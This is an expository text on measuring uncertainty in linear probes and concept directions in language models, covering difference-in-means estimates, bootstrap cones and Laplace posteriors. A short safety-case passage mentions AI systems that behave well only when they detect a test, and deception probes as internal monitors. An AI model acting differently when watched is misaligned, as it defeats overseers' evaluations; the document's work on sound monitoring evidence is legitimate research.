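# Uncertainty about where a neural network represents a concept

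## What probes find and what can be uncertain about it

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network represents. A researcher runs the network on examples with known labels, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the researcher usually concludes that the network represents the concept behind the labels, and often also specifies the layer and direction in which it does so.

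Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes on networks that recognise images. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the technique to truthfulness in language models, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A probe estimates a concept's location from a finite set of examples, and a different set would have given a somewhat different estimate. Researchers have seldom measured that difference. Wang, Ku and colleagues surveyed earlier probing methods in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) and knew of none that measured uncertainty.

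### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so it represents every token as 32 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Truth makes a convenient running example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. To probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model each statement and stores the activation at one layer over the closing full stop, because by that token the model has been able to gather information from the whole sentence. Call this vector $h_i$ for statement $i$, after subtracting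 the average over all the statements, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted to such data is a logistic regression:

$$p_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid h_i) = \sigma(w^\top h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weight vector $w$ has one coefficient per coordinate of the activation. The probe multiplies each coordinate by its coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and the points with that sum form a flat boundary in activation space, perpendicular to $w$.

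Training means choosing the $w$ that minimises a loss. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give the standard form:

$$J(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the length of $w$. The penalty matters a lot here because the curated datasets of Marks and Tegmark hold at most 1,980 statements each, while the probe has 4,096 coefficients. With fewer statements than coefficients, there are almost always many weight vectors that classify every training statement correctly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as $w$ gets longer, so it has no minimum. The penalty gives the loss a single minimum.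 Researchers have to choose the penalty's strength $\alpha$, and Mehrafarin and Konstas did so by testing values from 0.0001 to 1,000 on held-out data.

### Two estimates of a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. One candidate is the weight vector $w$. The other is the difference in means, $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, which needs no training and is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

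*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why a classifier's weights often point in a different direction from the difference in means. The paper is about brain recordings, but the argument also applies directly to neural networks. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first contains the truth signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as sentence length, so $x_1 = s + d$. The second contains only the disturbance, so $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the signal, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. Half of its weight is on a coordinate that contains no information about truth and is used only to cancel the disturbance. The difference in means is proportional to $(1, 0)$, as long as true and false statements are equally long on average.

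A further example of theirs has numbers that a reader can check. The two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only $x_1$ differs between them, and both have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For classes of this kind, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which here is $(1, 2)$. The uninformative coordinate gets twice the weight of the informative one, and the weight vector is 63 degrees from the difference in means. Along $x_1$ alone, the class means are 3 apart and the noise has variance 1.02. Adding $2x_2$ leaves the gap at 3 but, because the covariance is negative, cuts the variance to $1.02 + 4(0.15) - 4(0.30) = 0.42$. The correlation with the label rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis rather than logistic regression, but Marks and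 Tegmark prove that the two give the same direction when data are unlimited and the classes share a covariance matrix.

The gap can be wider in real models. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to recognise the points in a model's written reasoning where its activations are already enough to produce the right answer. They then multiplied each probe's weight vector by the covariance of the activations, a correction that Haufe and colleagues had proposed for turning a classifier's weights into a description of the data. The median cosine between the corrected vector and the difference in means was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The median cosine between the raw and corrected vectors was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees.

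The penalty also affects which direction the probe finds. With balanced classes and a very large $\alpha$, the minimiser of $J$ shrinks towards zero and its direction approaches that of $\delta$. With a tiny $\alpha$ and separable data, its direction approaches the normal of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. So when a researcher reports "the truth direction" from a logistic probe, it lies somewhere in this range, at a point partly determined by the setting of $\alpha$.

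The weight vector is better for telling true statements from false ones. The difference in means describes how activations shift between the two sets of statements, which seems closer to what people mean by a representation, but it also includes anything else that differs on average between the sets, such as wording. More data would make both estimates more precise, but it would not show which one to call the representation.

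### Four questions in one

A claim about where a network represents a concept often combines several claims. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts the truth of statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is already determining truth in its early to middle processing steps. The accuracy shows that truth can be decoded from the activations. Other evidence is needed to show that the model itself determines truth, and that it does so in those layers.

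Researchers test whether a concept is decodable by measuring a probe's accuracy on new examples, but that accuracy means little without a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the Marks and Tegmark statements, without a language model. The classifiers scored 46% on the city statements (95% interval: 40% to 52%), which is no better than guessing, and 99% on statements of the form "x is larger than y" (95% interval: 97% to 100%). A probe's 99% accuracy on the number statements is therefore not evidence about the model. The useful error bar is on the difference between the probe's accuracy and the baseline's, since even a very precise estimate of the probe's accuracy can support no conclusion by itself.

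If the concept is decodable, one can estimate the direction along which it can be decoded. This estimate is a vector, and separate intervals for its 4,096 coordinates would be nearly useless because they would leave out how the coordinates vary together. The uncertainty is better pictured as a cone around the estimate, with, say, 95% of the plausible directions lying within 20 degrees of it. The cone has to be reported with the name of the estimate, because the weight vector and the difference in means are not equally stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the weight vector moves much more than the difference in means when the training questions change.

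For layers and neurons, the location is an item from a list. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the truth of simple city statements was almost perfectly decodable from layer 4, while the correctness of arithmetic emerged much later. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, which suggests that they had picked up some surface feature of the sentence. Uncertainty about the best layer can be expressed as a set of layers that the data do not distinguish, or as a probability for each layer. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes on Qwen scored 0.795, 0.796 and 0.794 at layers 23, 25 and 27, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No two of these layers differed significantly, so the scores do not justify naming layer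 25 as the location. For a single neuron, the corresponding measure is how often it would be selected if the analysis were repeated on new data. Haufe and colleagues also warn that a large weight may mark a neuron that only cancels noise.

A vector can predict truth without affecting what the model does next, so researchers intervene to test whether the network uses the concept. Marks and Tegmark added a candidate direction to the activations while the model was judging a false statement, and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. On Llama-2-13B, with directions estimated from the city statements, the weight vector scored 0.13 and the difference in means 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.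 An error bar for use is an interval around such an effect. The effect also needs a baseline, because a difference in means taken from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70 in the same test. Even an interval well above zero would therefore not have shown that the direction carried truth in particular.

### What an interval means

Error bars on a chart can show either a confidence interval or a credible interval, and the two look identical. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if someone repeated the whole study many times with fresh data. People very often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value, but it describes the procedure. A 95% credible interval does give that probability, but it depends on a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown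 before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, and the interval covers 95% of the posterior probability. The two intervals are usually close when there is plenty of data and few unknowns. They may not be when a probe has thousands of coefficients and is fitted to a thousand or so statements, and the credible interval may then depend heavily on the prior.

Uncertainty can also be either aleatory or epistemic, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit. This uncertainty is aleatory, because the category itself is blurred and asking more people would not change the result. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket. This uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from having seen only one example and more examples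 would remove it. When an ordinary probe returns a probability of 0.6 for a statement, we cannot tell from that number which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

### Why a probe might appear in a safety case

These distinctions matter in practice because probe results have begun to appear in arguments about whether AI systems are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim of what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two.

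Behavioural tests show what a system did during the test, so a system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass them. Evidence from inside the network, such as a probe's output, might help to identify such a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this "mechanistic" evidence among the kinds used in AI safety cases. A developer might argue, for instance, that a probe for deception detected none throughout a set of high-stakes tasks.

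Probes can also serve as safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed Google's deployment of probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. In the same work, probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones, so an error rate measured on one kind of traffic may not hold for another.

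A monitor for harmful requests needs the concept to be decodable from the traffic it will be used on, and it hardly matters whether the model uses the direction. To conclude from a deception probe's low reading that a model is not being deceptive, we need much more. The probe must have found the right direction, and the low reading must mean that deception was absent rather than that the probe had too few training examples to detect it.

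## How far a concept direction moves when the sample changes

A deception probe trained on too few examples can miss deception because its direction is wrong. The likely size of the error depends on sampling variation, which is how much the estimated direction would change if the researcher drew a new sample. Statisticians therefore treat the estimated direction as a random vector and the researcher's result as one draw of it.

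The covariance matrix of this random vector describes how its possible values scatter around their average. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and their sum is the total variance, which is the average squared distance of an estimate from the average estimate. The same total variance can mean a large or small change in direction, depending on the vector's length. Moving by 1 barely turns a vector of length 100 but can turn a vector of length 1 by 60 degrees.

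### Variance that falls as 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how the total variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) depends on the number of examples. A CAV is a concept direction estimated from concept examples and comparison examples, most often in image models. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of randomly chosen pictures, and keeps the classifier's weight vector. Two researchers who use the same striped pictures but different random ones will get different vectors.

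Let $w_N$ be the weight vector of a logistic regression with an L2 penalty and $N$ comparison examples, while the concept examples stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, as $N$ grows,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w_N) \approx \frac{\Sigma_w}{N}.$$

The estimates have a bell-shaped distribution around a limit $w_\infty$. Using ten times as many comparison examples cuts their total variance by a factor of ten, so the typical distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. The proof requires that comparison examples lie on every side of the concept's average activation and that extreme activations be rare. Wenkmann and Garreau assume without proof that the weight vector converges.

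The matrix $\Sigma_w$ has the form $H^{-1}VH^{-1}$, where $V$ measures how much the loss gradient varies across comparison examples and $H$ measures how sharply the penalised loss curves around its minimum. The same kind of curvature sets the spread in a Laplace approximation to a posterior. Comparison examples that the classifier scores as similar to the concept count exponentially more in both matrices, so a few of them can account for much of the variation. A stronger penalty adds to $H$ and lowers the variance, but it also moves the limit $w_\infty$. It also shortens the weight vector, which lowers total variance even if the direction is no steadier.

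To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value, each with a fresh random draw of comparison examples. They repeated the procedure ten times, using images, census tables, film reviews, and models that combine images with text. In all four settings, total variance fell roughly as $1/N$. In the census data, the random starting point of training made almost no difference, so the variation came from the examples.

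How quickly the variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) falls as the number of comparison examples, $N$, grows differs widely between methods. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however many comparison examples are added. If the variance were proportional to $1/N$, it would fall 30-fold between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$. Their fitted curves imply a 21-fold fall for the difference in means, 7-fold for logistic regression and 1.6-fold for a linear support vector machine. The support vector machine is trained with stochastic gradient descent, whose randomness may explain part of the remaining variance. Scores that researchers compute from CAVs to measure a concept's influence can also stay noisy while the CAV itself becomes stable.

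With fixed concept examples, the total variance of the difference in means is exactly the total variance of a single comparison activation divided by $N$. On the census data, it was also the most stable method for any given computing time, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it to anyone who needs a stable direction.

This theory holds the concept examples fixed. That suits the usual situation with CAVs, where random pictures are easy to get and labelled ones are scarce. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples per concept on average. But the resulting variance leaves out how much the CAV would change with a different 50 striped pictures, and in practice this variation can be larger than the variation from the random pictures. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that CAVs became steadier as the number of concept examples grew.

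### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

We can calculate how large these effects are for the difference in means. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and that within each class every coordinate varies independently with variance 1. Suppose also that the true class means are 8 apart. A classifier that used the true direction and put its threshold midway between the means, 4 standard deviations from each, would make about 3 errors in 100,000.

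The researcher has $n_+$ true statements and $n_-$ false ones, and computes $\hat\delta = \delta + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the true difference and $\varepsilon$ is sampling error. With 100 statements per class, the error in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Over 4,096 coordinates, these small errors add up to a vector about 9 long, which is longer than the true difference. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to any given direction, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of $\hat\delta$, and the cosine with the truth follows:

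$$\cos(\hat\delta, \delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)}} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{64 + 81.9}} \approx 0.66.$$

The estimate is 49 degrees away from the true direction. Two researchers with separate samples of this size would get directions 64 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.44), because their errors are also perpendicular to each other.

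Yet both probes would work well. Along the estimated direction, the class means are $8 \times 0.66 = 5.3$ apart, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. A threshold midway between the means is 2.65 standard deviations from each, which gives an accuracy of 99.6%.

| Concept examples | Comparison examples | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Accuracy with the best threshold |
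|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.66 (49°) | 0.44 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 (20°) | 0.89 | 99.99% |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.66 (49°) | 0.44 | 99.6% |

With ten times as much data in both classes, a poor estimate of the direction becomes fairly good, but test accuracy rises by less than half a percentage point. Test accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a researcher knows a direction. Getting within about 8 degrees of the true direction would take roughly 6,300 statements per class.

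The last row shows how a shortage of concept examples limits accuracy. The error depends on $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$, which is 0.02 with 100 examples of each kind and also with 50 concept examples and infinitely many comparison examples. With only 50 striped pictures, then, adding random comparison pictures can never bring the error below what 100 of each would give. Repeated runs can hide this problem. If a researcher keeps the same 50 concept examples and redraws 300 comparison examples for every run, the resulting directions will have a cosine similarity of 0.91 with each other, although each is 51 degrees from the true direction. They are similar because they share the error that comes from the concept examples.

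The cosine between directions estimated from two fully independent samples is more informative. In this example, it equals the square of each direction's cosine with the true direction, so its square root estimates how close either one is to the true direction. A researcher can split the data in half, estimate a direction from each half and take the square root of the cosine between them. The result describes the accuracy of a direction estimated from half the data, so the direction estimated from all the data should be somewhat more accurate.

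In real activations, some coordinates vary more than others. The formula for the cosine still works as an approximation if we replace $d$ by the total variance of an activation. Suppose the total stays at 4,096, but half of it lies in 16 coordinates that carry none of the concept. With so much of the sampling error in a few dimensions, the size of that error varies more between samples. The cosine with the truth still centres on about 0.66, but it ranges from roughly 0.60 to 0.73, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 under equal variances. The cone of plausible directions is also much wider towards those 16 coordinates.

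With 100 statements per class, accuracy falls from 99.6% to about 67%, even though the average angle from the true direction is much the same. The estimated direction now leans towards the noisiest coordinates, so the noise along it has a standard deviation of about 6 instead of 1. Logistic regression can avoid most of this loss by giving noisy coordinates little weight. Researchers can also rescale the coordinates first, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did before fitting their probes, so that a few high-variance dimensions do not dominate.

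### How much directions move in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how far probe weight vectors and differences in means move on the same data. They divided each task's questions into five groups and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different group each time. For each of their 150 probes, they then found the two least similar of the five versions. The median cosine between these two was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for weight vectors (angles of 35 and 33 degrees), and 0.99 in both models for the difference in means (8 degrees).

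Any two versions had three of their four training folds in common, and two averages that share three quarters of their data have a cosine of about 0.75 even if the data are pure noise. The cosine of 0.82 is not far above that. If weight vectors behaved like averages, those from two entirely separate samples of the same size would have a cosine of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.96 for two differences in means. The 0.3 is rough and probably too low, because weight vectors are not simple averages and the 0.82 comes from the least similar of ten pairs, but the difference between the methods is still large.

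The probe's weight vector is less stable because cancelling the noise in thousands of coordinates requires estimating how they vary together. The difference in means doesn't use this estimate, and the example with 16 noisy coordinates shows how much accuracy can drop without it.

A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute it by averaging the differences in activations between paired contrasting prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For most datasets, the cosine similarity with a vector from 500 pairs was above 0.9 at 100 samples and above 0.95 at 150.

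These directions stabilize much faster as the sample grows than the one in the worked example, and pairing probably explains part of the difference. When two prompts share most of their wording, their activations also share much of their noise, which subtraction removes. If the noise in the two activations has a correlation of 0.75, 100 pairs estimate the direction as precisely as 400 unpaired examples per class. The comparison also slightly overstates the stability, because the 500-pair vector has its own sampling error and any pairs it shares with a smaller sample raise the cosine.

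Braun also found that steering works more reliably when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. How much these differences scatter depends on the concept and the prompts, and adding more pairs will not reduce it. With enough pairs, a researcher can estimate the average difference very precisely even when it describes hardly any single pair well. A narrow cone around a direction therefore does not mean that all examples of the concept move activations along it.

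*CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that builds steering vectors from a circuit, meaning a set of internal features and the connections between them. When the researchers drew the contrasting examples twice on Gemma-2-2B, using different random seeds, the resulting steering vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The circuits were less stable. Of the connections that appeared in either circuit, 77% appeared in both for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. Averaging over many features hides changes in which features are present, so a stable direction is weak evidence for the particular features and connections used to build it. The test used only two draws from a fixed pool of examples, which is too few to put an error bar on the cosines.

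### The bootstrap

Drawing several fresh datasets to see how much a truth direction moves is usually impractical. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing new samples from the one dataset available, treating it as if it were the whole population.

1. Estimate the direction from the original $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false statements.
2. Draw $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false statements from the same data with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
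3. Repeat the whole estimation on the new sample, including any rescaling of coordinates and the choice of penalty.
4. Scale the new direction to length 1 and record its angle to the original direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or so, and find the angle that 95% of the resampled directions stay within.

That angle is the half-width of the cone around the estimate. If the estimate varies much more in some directions than in others, a researcher can also report intervals for the cosine between the estimate and particular directions, such as one for sentence length.

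In step 3, researchers often choose the penalty by training on part of the sample and testing on the rest. A resample contains duplicates, and if copies of one statement end up in both parts, memorisation raises the test score, which favours a penalty that is too weak. All copies of a statement should therefore stay in the same part.

The cone can be too narrow in high dimensions, even for the difference in means. In the worked example with 100 statements per class, the resampled directions lie about 37 degrees from the original estimate, but that estimate lies 49 degrees from the true direction. This happens because sampling error has already lengthened the estimate from 8 to about 12, and the same amount of further noise turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. The problem almost disappears with 1,000 statements per class, where the bootstrap gives 19 degrees and the correct angle is 20.

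There is a simple repair for the difference in means. The average squared distance between the resampled vectors and the original one, before any scaling to length 1, estimates the squared length of the sampling error. Dividing it by the squared length of the original estimate gives the share of the estimate that is noise:

$$\cos^2(\hat\delta, \delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert\hat\delta^* - \hat\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2},$$

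where $\hat\delta^*$ is a resampled difference in means. For 100 statements per class this gives 48 degrees, which is nearly right. If the right-hand side comes out near zero or below it, the data do not pin down a direction at all.

### Prompts that belong together

The bootstrap also assumes that the items it redraws are independent, but prompts often are not. If a researcher fills each of 20 sentence templates with 50 names, statements from the same template share wording that affects their activations. Redrawing the statements one by one would keep every template at about its original proportion, so the bootstrap would miss the variation that a new set of templates would bring.

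The standard remedy is to redraw whole templates, keeping all the statements from each one together. How much this matters depends on $\rho$, the share of the noise variance that statements from one template have in common. If each template supplies $m$ statements, then $n$ statements carry as much information about the mean as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that each class has 1,000 statements from 20 templates of its own, and that $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective number is then only 93 per class. In the equal-variance example the cosine with the truth would be about 0.65 instead of the 0.94 that 1,000 independent statements would give.

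Using the same templates for true and false statements helps, because a shift that affects both classes equally cancels in the difference between them. That difference can still vary if the network represents truth differently in different templates. Resampling whole templates captures this variation too, if there are enough of them. Four or five are too few for the bootstrap to work well, and with only one it can't estimate variation between templates at all. The bootstrap also can't show how the direction would change on a different dataset.

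The same caution applies to activations from a single text. Mehrafarin and Konstas had an average of 185 labelled activations per question for Llama, all from one chain of reasoning. Because these are strongly correlated, the two researchers kept all activations from the same question in the same fold. A bootstrap on such data would have to resample questions (250 in most of their tasks) rather than the tens of thousands of individual activations.

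### When there are too many coefficients

The bootstrap has a more basic problem with weight vectors, which is that it can misjudge the uncertainty in even a single coefficient. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested whether it gives a correct 95% confidence interval for one coefficient in linear regression, which predicts a continuous number from $p$ measurements on each of $n$ examples. In simulations with 500 examples, well-behaved data and a correct model, both standard versions of the bootstrap failed once $p$ was a sizeable fraction of $n$. One gave intervals that were too narrow, and the other gave intervals that were too wide.

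The residual bootstrap keeps the measurements fixed and creates new outcomes by adding a randomly drawn residual to each example's fitted value. The residuals are the gaps between outcomes and predictions in the original fit. When the model has many coefficients, it fits part of the noise, so the residuals are too small. In least-squares regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ examples, their variance is about $1 - p/n$ times that of the true errors. At $p/n = 0.5$, the bootstrap uses about half the true error variance, which makes its intervals too narrow. El Karoui and Purdom found that 95% intervals missed the true coefficient about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

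The pairs bootstrap redraws whole examples, each with its measurements and outcome, as in the steps above. Because some examples are drawn more than once, each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Fitting the same number of coefficients to fewer distinct examples is harder, so the refitted coefficients vary too much. At $p/n = 0.5$, the intervals were 80% wider than necessary for bell-shaped data and up to 3.5 times the correct width for data with more extreme values. When $p/n$ is above about 0.63, a resample usually has fewer distinct examples than coefficients, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

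The jackknife, which leaves out one example at a time, does no better. For least squares with bell-shaped data, it overestimates the variance by a factor of $1/(1-p/n)$, which is 2 when $p/n = 0.5$. Most corrections require knowing how the data are distributed. El Karoui and Purdom corrected the pairs bootstrap by mixing the random number of copies of each example with a constant, but the right mixture depended on $p/n$ and on the distribution of the measurements. When $p/n$ was 0.5, the correct mixing weight was 0.92, and using 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large. The residual bootstrap is easier to correct for least squares, because each residual only has to be enlarged by a known factor.

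Probes on language models usually have a ratio of coefficients to statements above this range. A probe with 4,096 coefficients and 1,980 statements has a ratio of about 2, and it has a solution only because of the penalty. El Karoui and Purdom did not study penalised logistic regression, so their percentages do not carry over, but the pairs bootstrap has the same underlying problem here because each refit uses only about 63% of the distinct statements. The penalty has an opposing effect. It pulls every refit towards the same shorter, simpler solution, which can make the directions look steadier than they are. Which effect is larger will vary from probe to probe.

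A researcher can test this by simulation: choose a direction, generate artificial activations with the same covariance as the real ones, fit the probe and run the bootstrap, then count how often the cone contains the weight vector that unlimited artificial data would give with the same penalty per example. The test is informative only to the extent that the artificial data resemble the real data. A researcher can also reduce the number of dimensions before probing, for example to the 50 directions along which activations vary most in separate, unlabelled text. The ratio of dimensions to statements then falls to 0.025 for 1,980 statements, where the ordinary bootstrap is much safer, but its cone covers only directions within those 50 dimensions.

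### Variation between training runs

A logistic probe with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so any two complete training runs on the same data should reach it. Probes with several layers can reach different solutions even on the same data, depending on the random seed used to start training. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs for Gemini with 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest loss on validation data and reported its loss on separate test data. Their loss is a weighted average of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

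An ordinary bootstrap could understate how much the reported loss would change with another 100 seeds. It redraws 100 seeds from the original 100 and picks the best of them each time. The best original seed appears in about 63% of these redraws and is picked whenever it appears, so most redraws give the same loss. The interval could shrink to almost zero width, even though a new set of seeds would have a different best seed.

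Kramár and colleagues used a smoothed bootstrap to calculate an interval for the test loss of the seed with the lowest validation loss. They plotted each seed as a point, with validation loss on one axis and test loss on the other, and put test loss on a scale that keeps losses between 0 and 1. After discarding failed runs, they replaced the points with a smooth probability distribution. They then drew 100 artificial seeds from it and recorded the test loss of the one with the lowest validation loss. They repeated this 20,000 times and used the middle 95% of the recorded losses as the interval.

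Choosing the best seed instead of a typical one lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003. Changing the design lowered it much more, from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best design, both with a typical seed. The leading designs were too close to rank. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected beat the two closest designs in 51% and 48% of bootstrap resamples.

These intervals describe variation between seeds on one training set and one test set. Kramár and colleagues also compared the probes with language models, which had no seeds to vary, so the intervals for those models reflect the limited size of the test set instead. The same chart shows both kinds of error bar, but their lengths measure different uncertainties. To compute a fuller interval for a probe, a researcher would resample both the training and test prompts and change the seed at every refit. This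 would take many more training runs, but probes are small, and each run takes little compute once the activations are stored.

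## The Laplace approximation to a posterior over probe weights

The bootstrap refits a probe about a thousand times, and its cone can be too wide or too narrow when coefficients outnumber statements. A Bayesian calculation needs only one fit. It keeps the data fixed, starts from a prior over weight vectors, and calculates a posterior, which describes how plausible each vector is given the labels. For a logistic probe the posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) recounts this history, reviews the method and provides a software library for it.

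### The exact posterior for linear regression

Linear regression needs no approximation, which makes it a good place to start. Suppose a probe predicts a number $y$, such as a film's star rating, as $w^\top h$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and stack the $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, with covariance and mean

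$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{s^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\Sigma X^\top y.$$

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) give this result in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, although their printed formula has the noise variance where the prior variance $\tau^2$ belongs.

The inverse of a variance is called a precision, and here the posterior precision is the sum of the precisions from the data and the prior. With 20 inputs, a single feature that is always 1 or −1, and noise and prior variances of 1, the data contribute a precision of 20 and the prior contributes 1, so the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{21} \approx 0.22$. If a feature is 0 in every input, the data contribute nothing and its weight keeps the prior's variance.

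### From the penalty to a posterior

A logistic probe with an L2 penalty already contains a Gaussian prior. To see this, multiply the loss $J$ from the first section by the number of statements:

$$L(w) = nJ(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{1}{n\alpha}.$$

The sum is the negative log of the probability that the probe assigns to the observed labels. The penalty is, up to a constant, the negative log of a Gaussian prior density with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of that probability and that density, and so to $e^{-L(w)}$. The trained weight vector $\hat w$ is therefore the posterior's peak.

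Because $\tau^2 = 1/(n\alpha)$, doubling the data without changing $\alpha$ halves the prior variance, which is easy to overlook. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RAPTOR*, a study of logistic probes on six language models. When they add the validation data for a final fit, they reduce the penalty by the same factor by which the sample grows, which keeps the prior unchanged.

At the peak the gradient of $L$ is zero, which gives

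$$\hat w = \tau^2\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i.$$

The fitted vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, and the statements that the probe gets most wrong have the largest weights. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply $L$ curves in each direction:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I.$$

It has the same two parts as in linear regression, but now each statement's contribution depends on the prediction. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is a quarter when the probe is undecided and almost zero when it is nearly certain. Because the slope at the peak is zero, $L(w)$ is close to $L(\hat w) + \frac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H (w-\hat w)$ nearby. Taking the exponential of minus this expression gives a Gaussian:

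$$w \mid \text{data} \;\approx\; \mathcal N(\hat w, H^{-1}).$$

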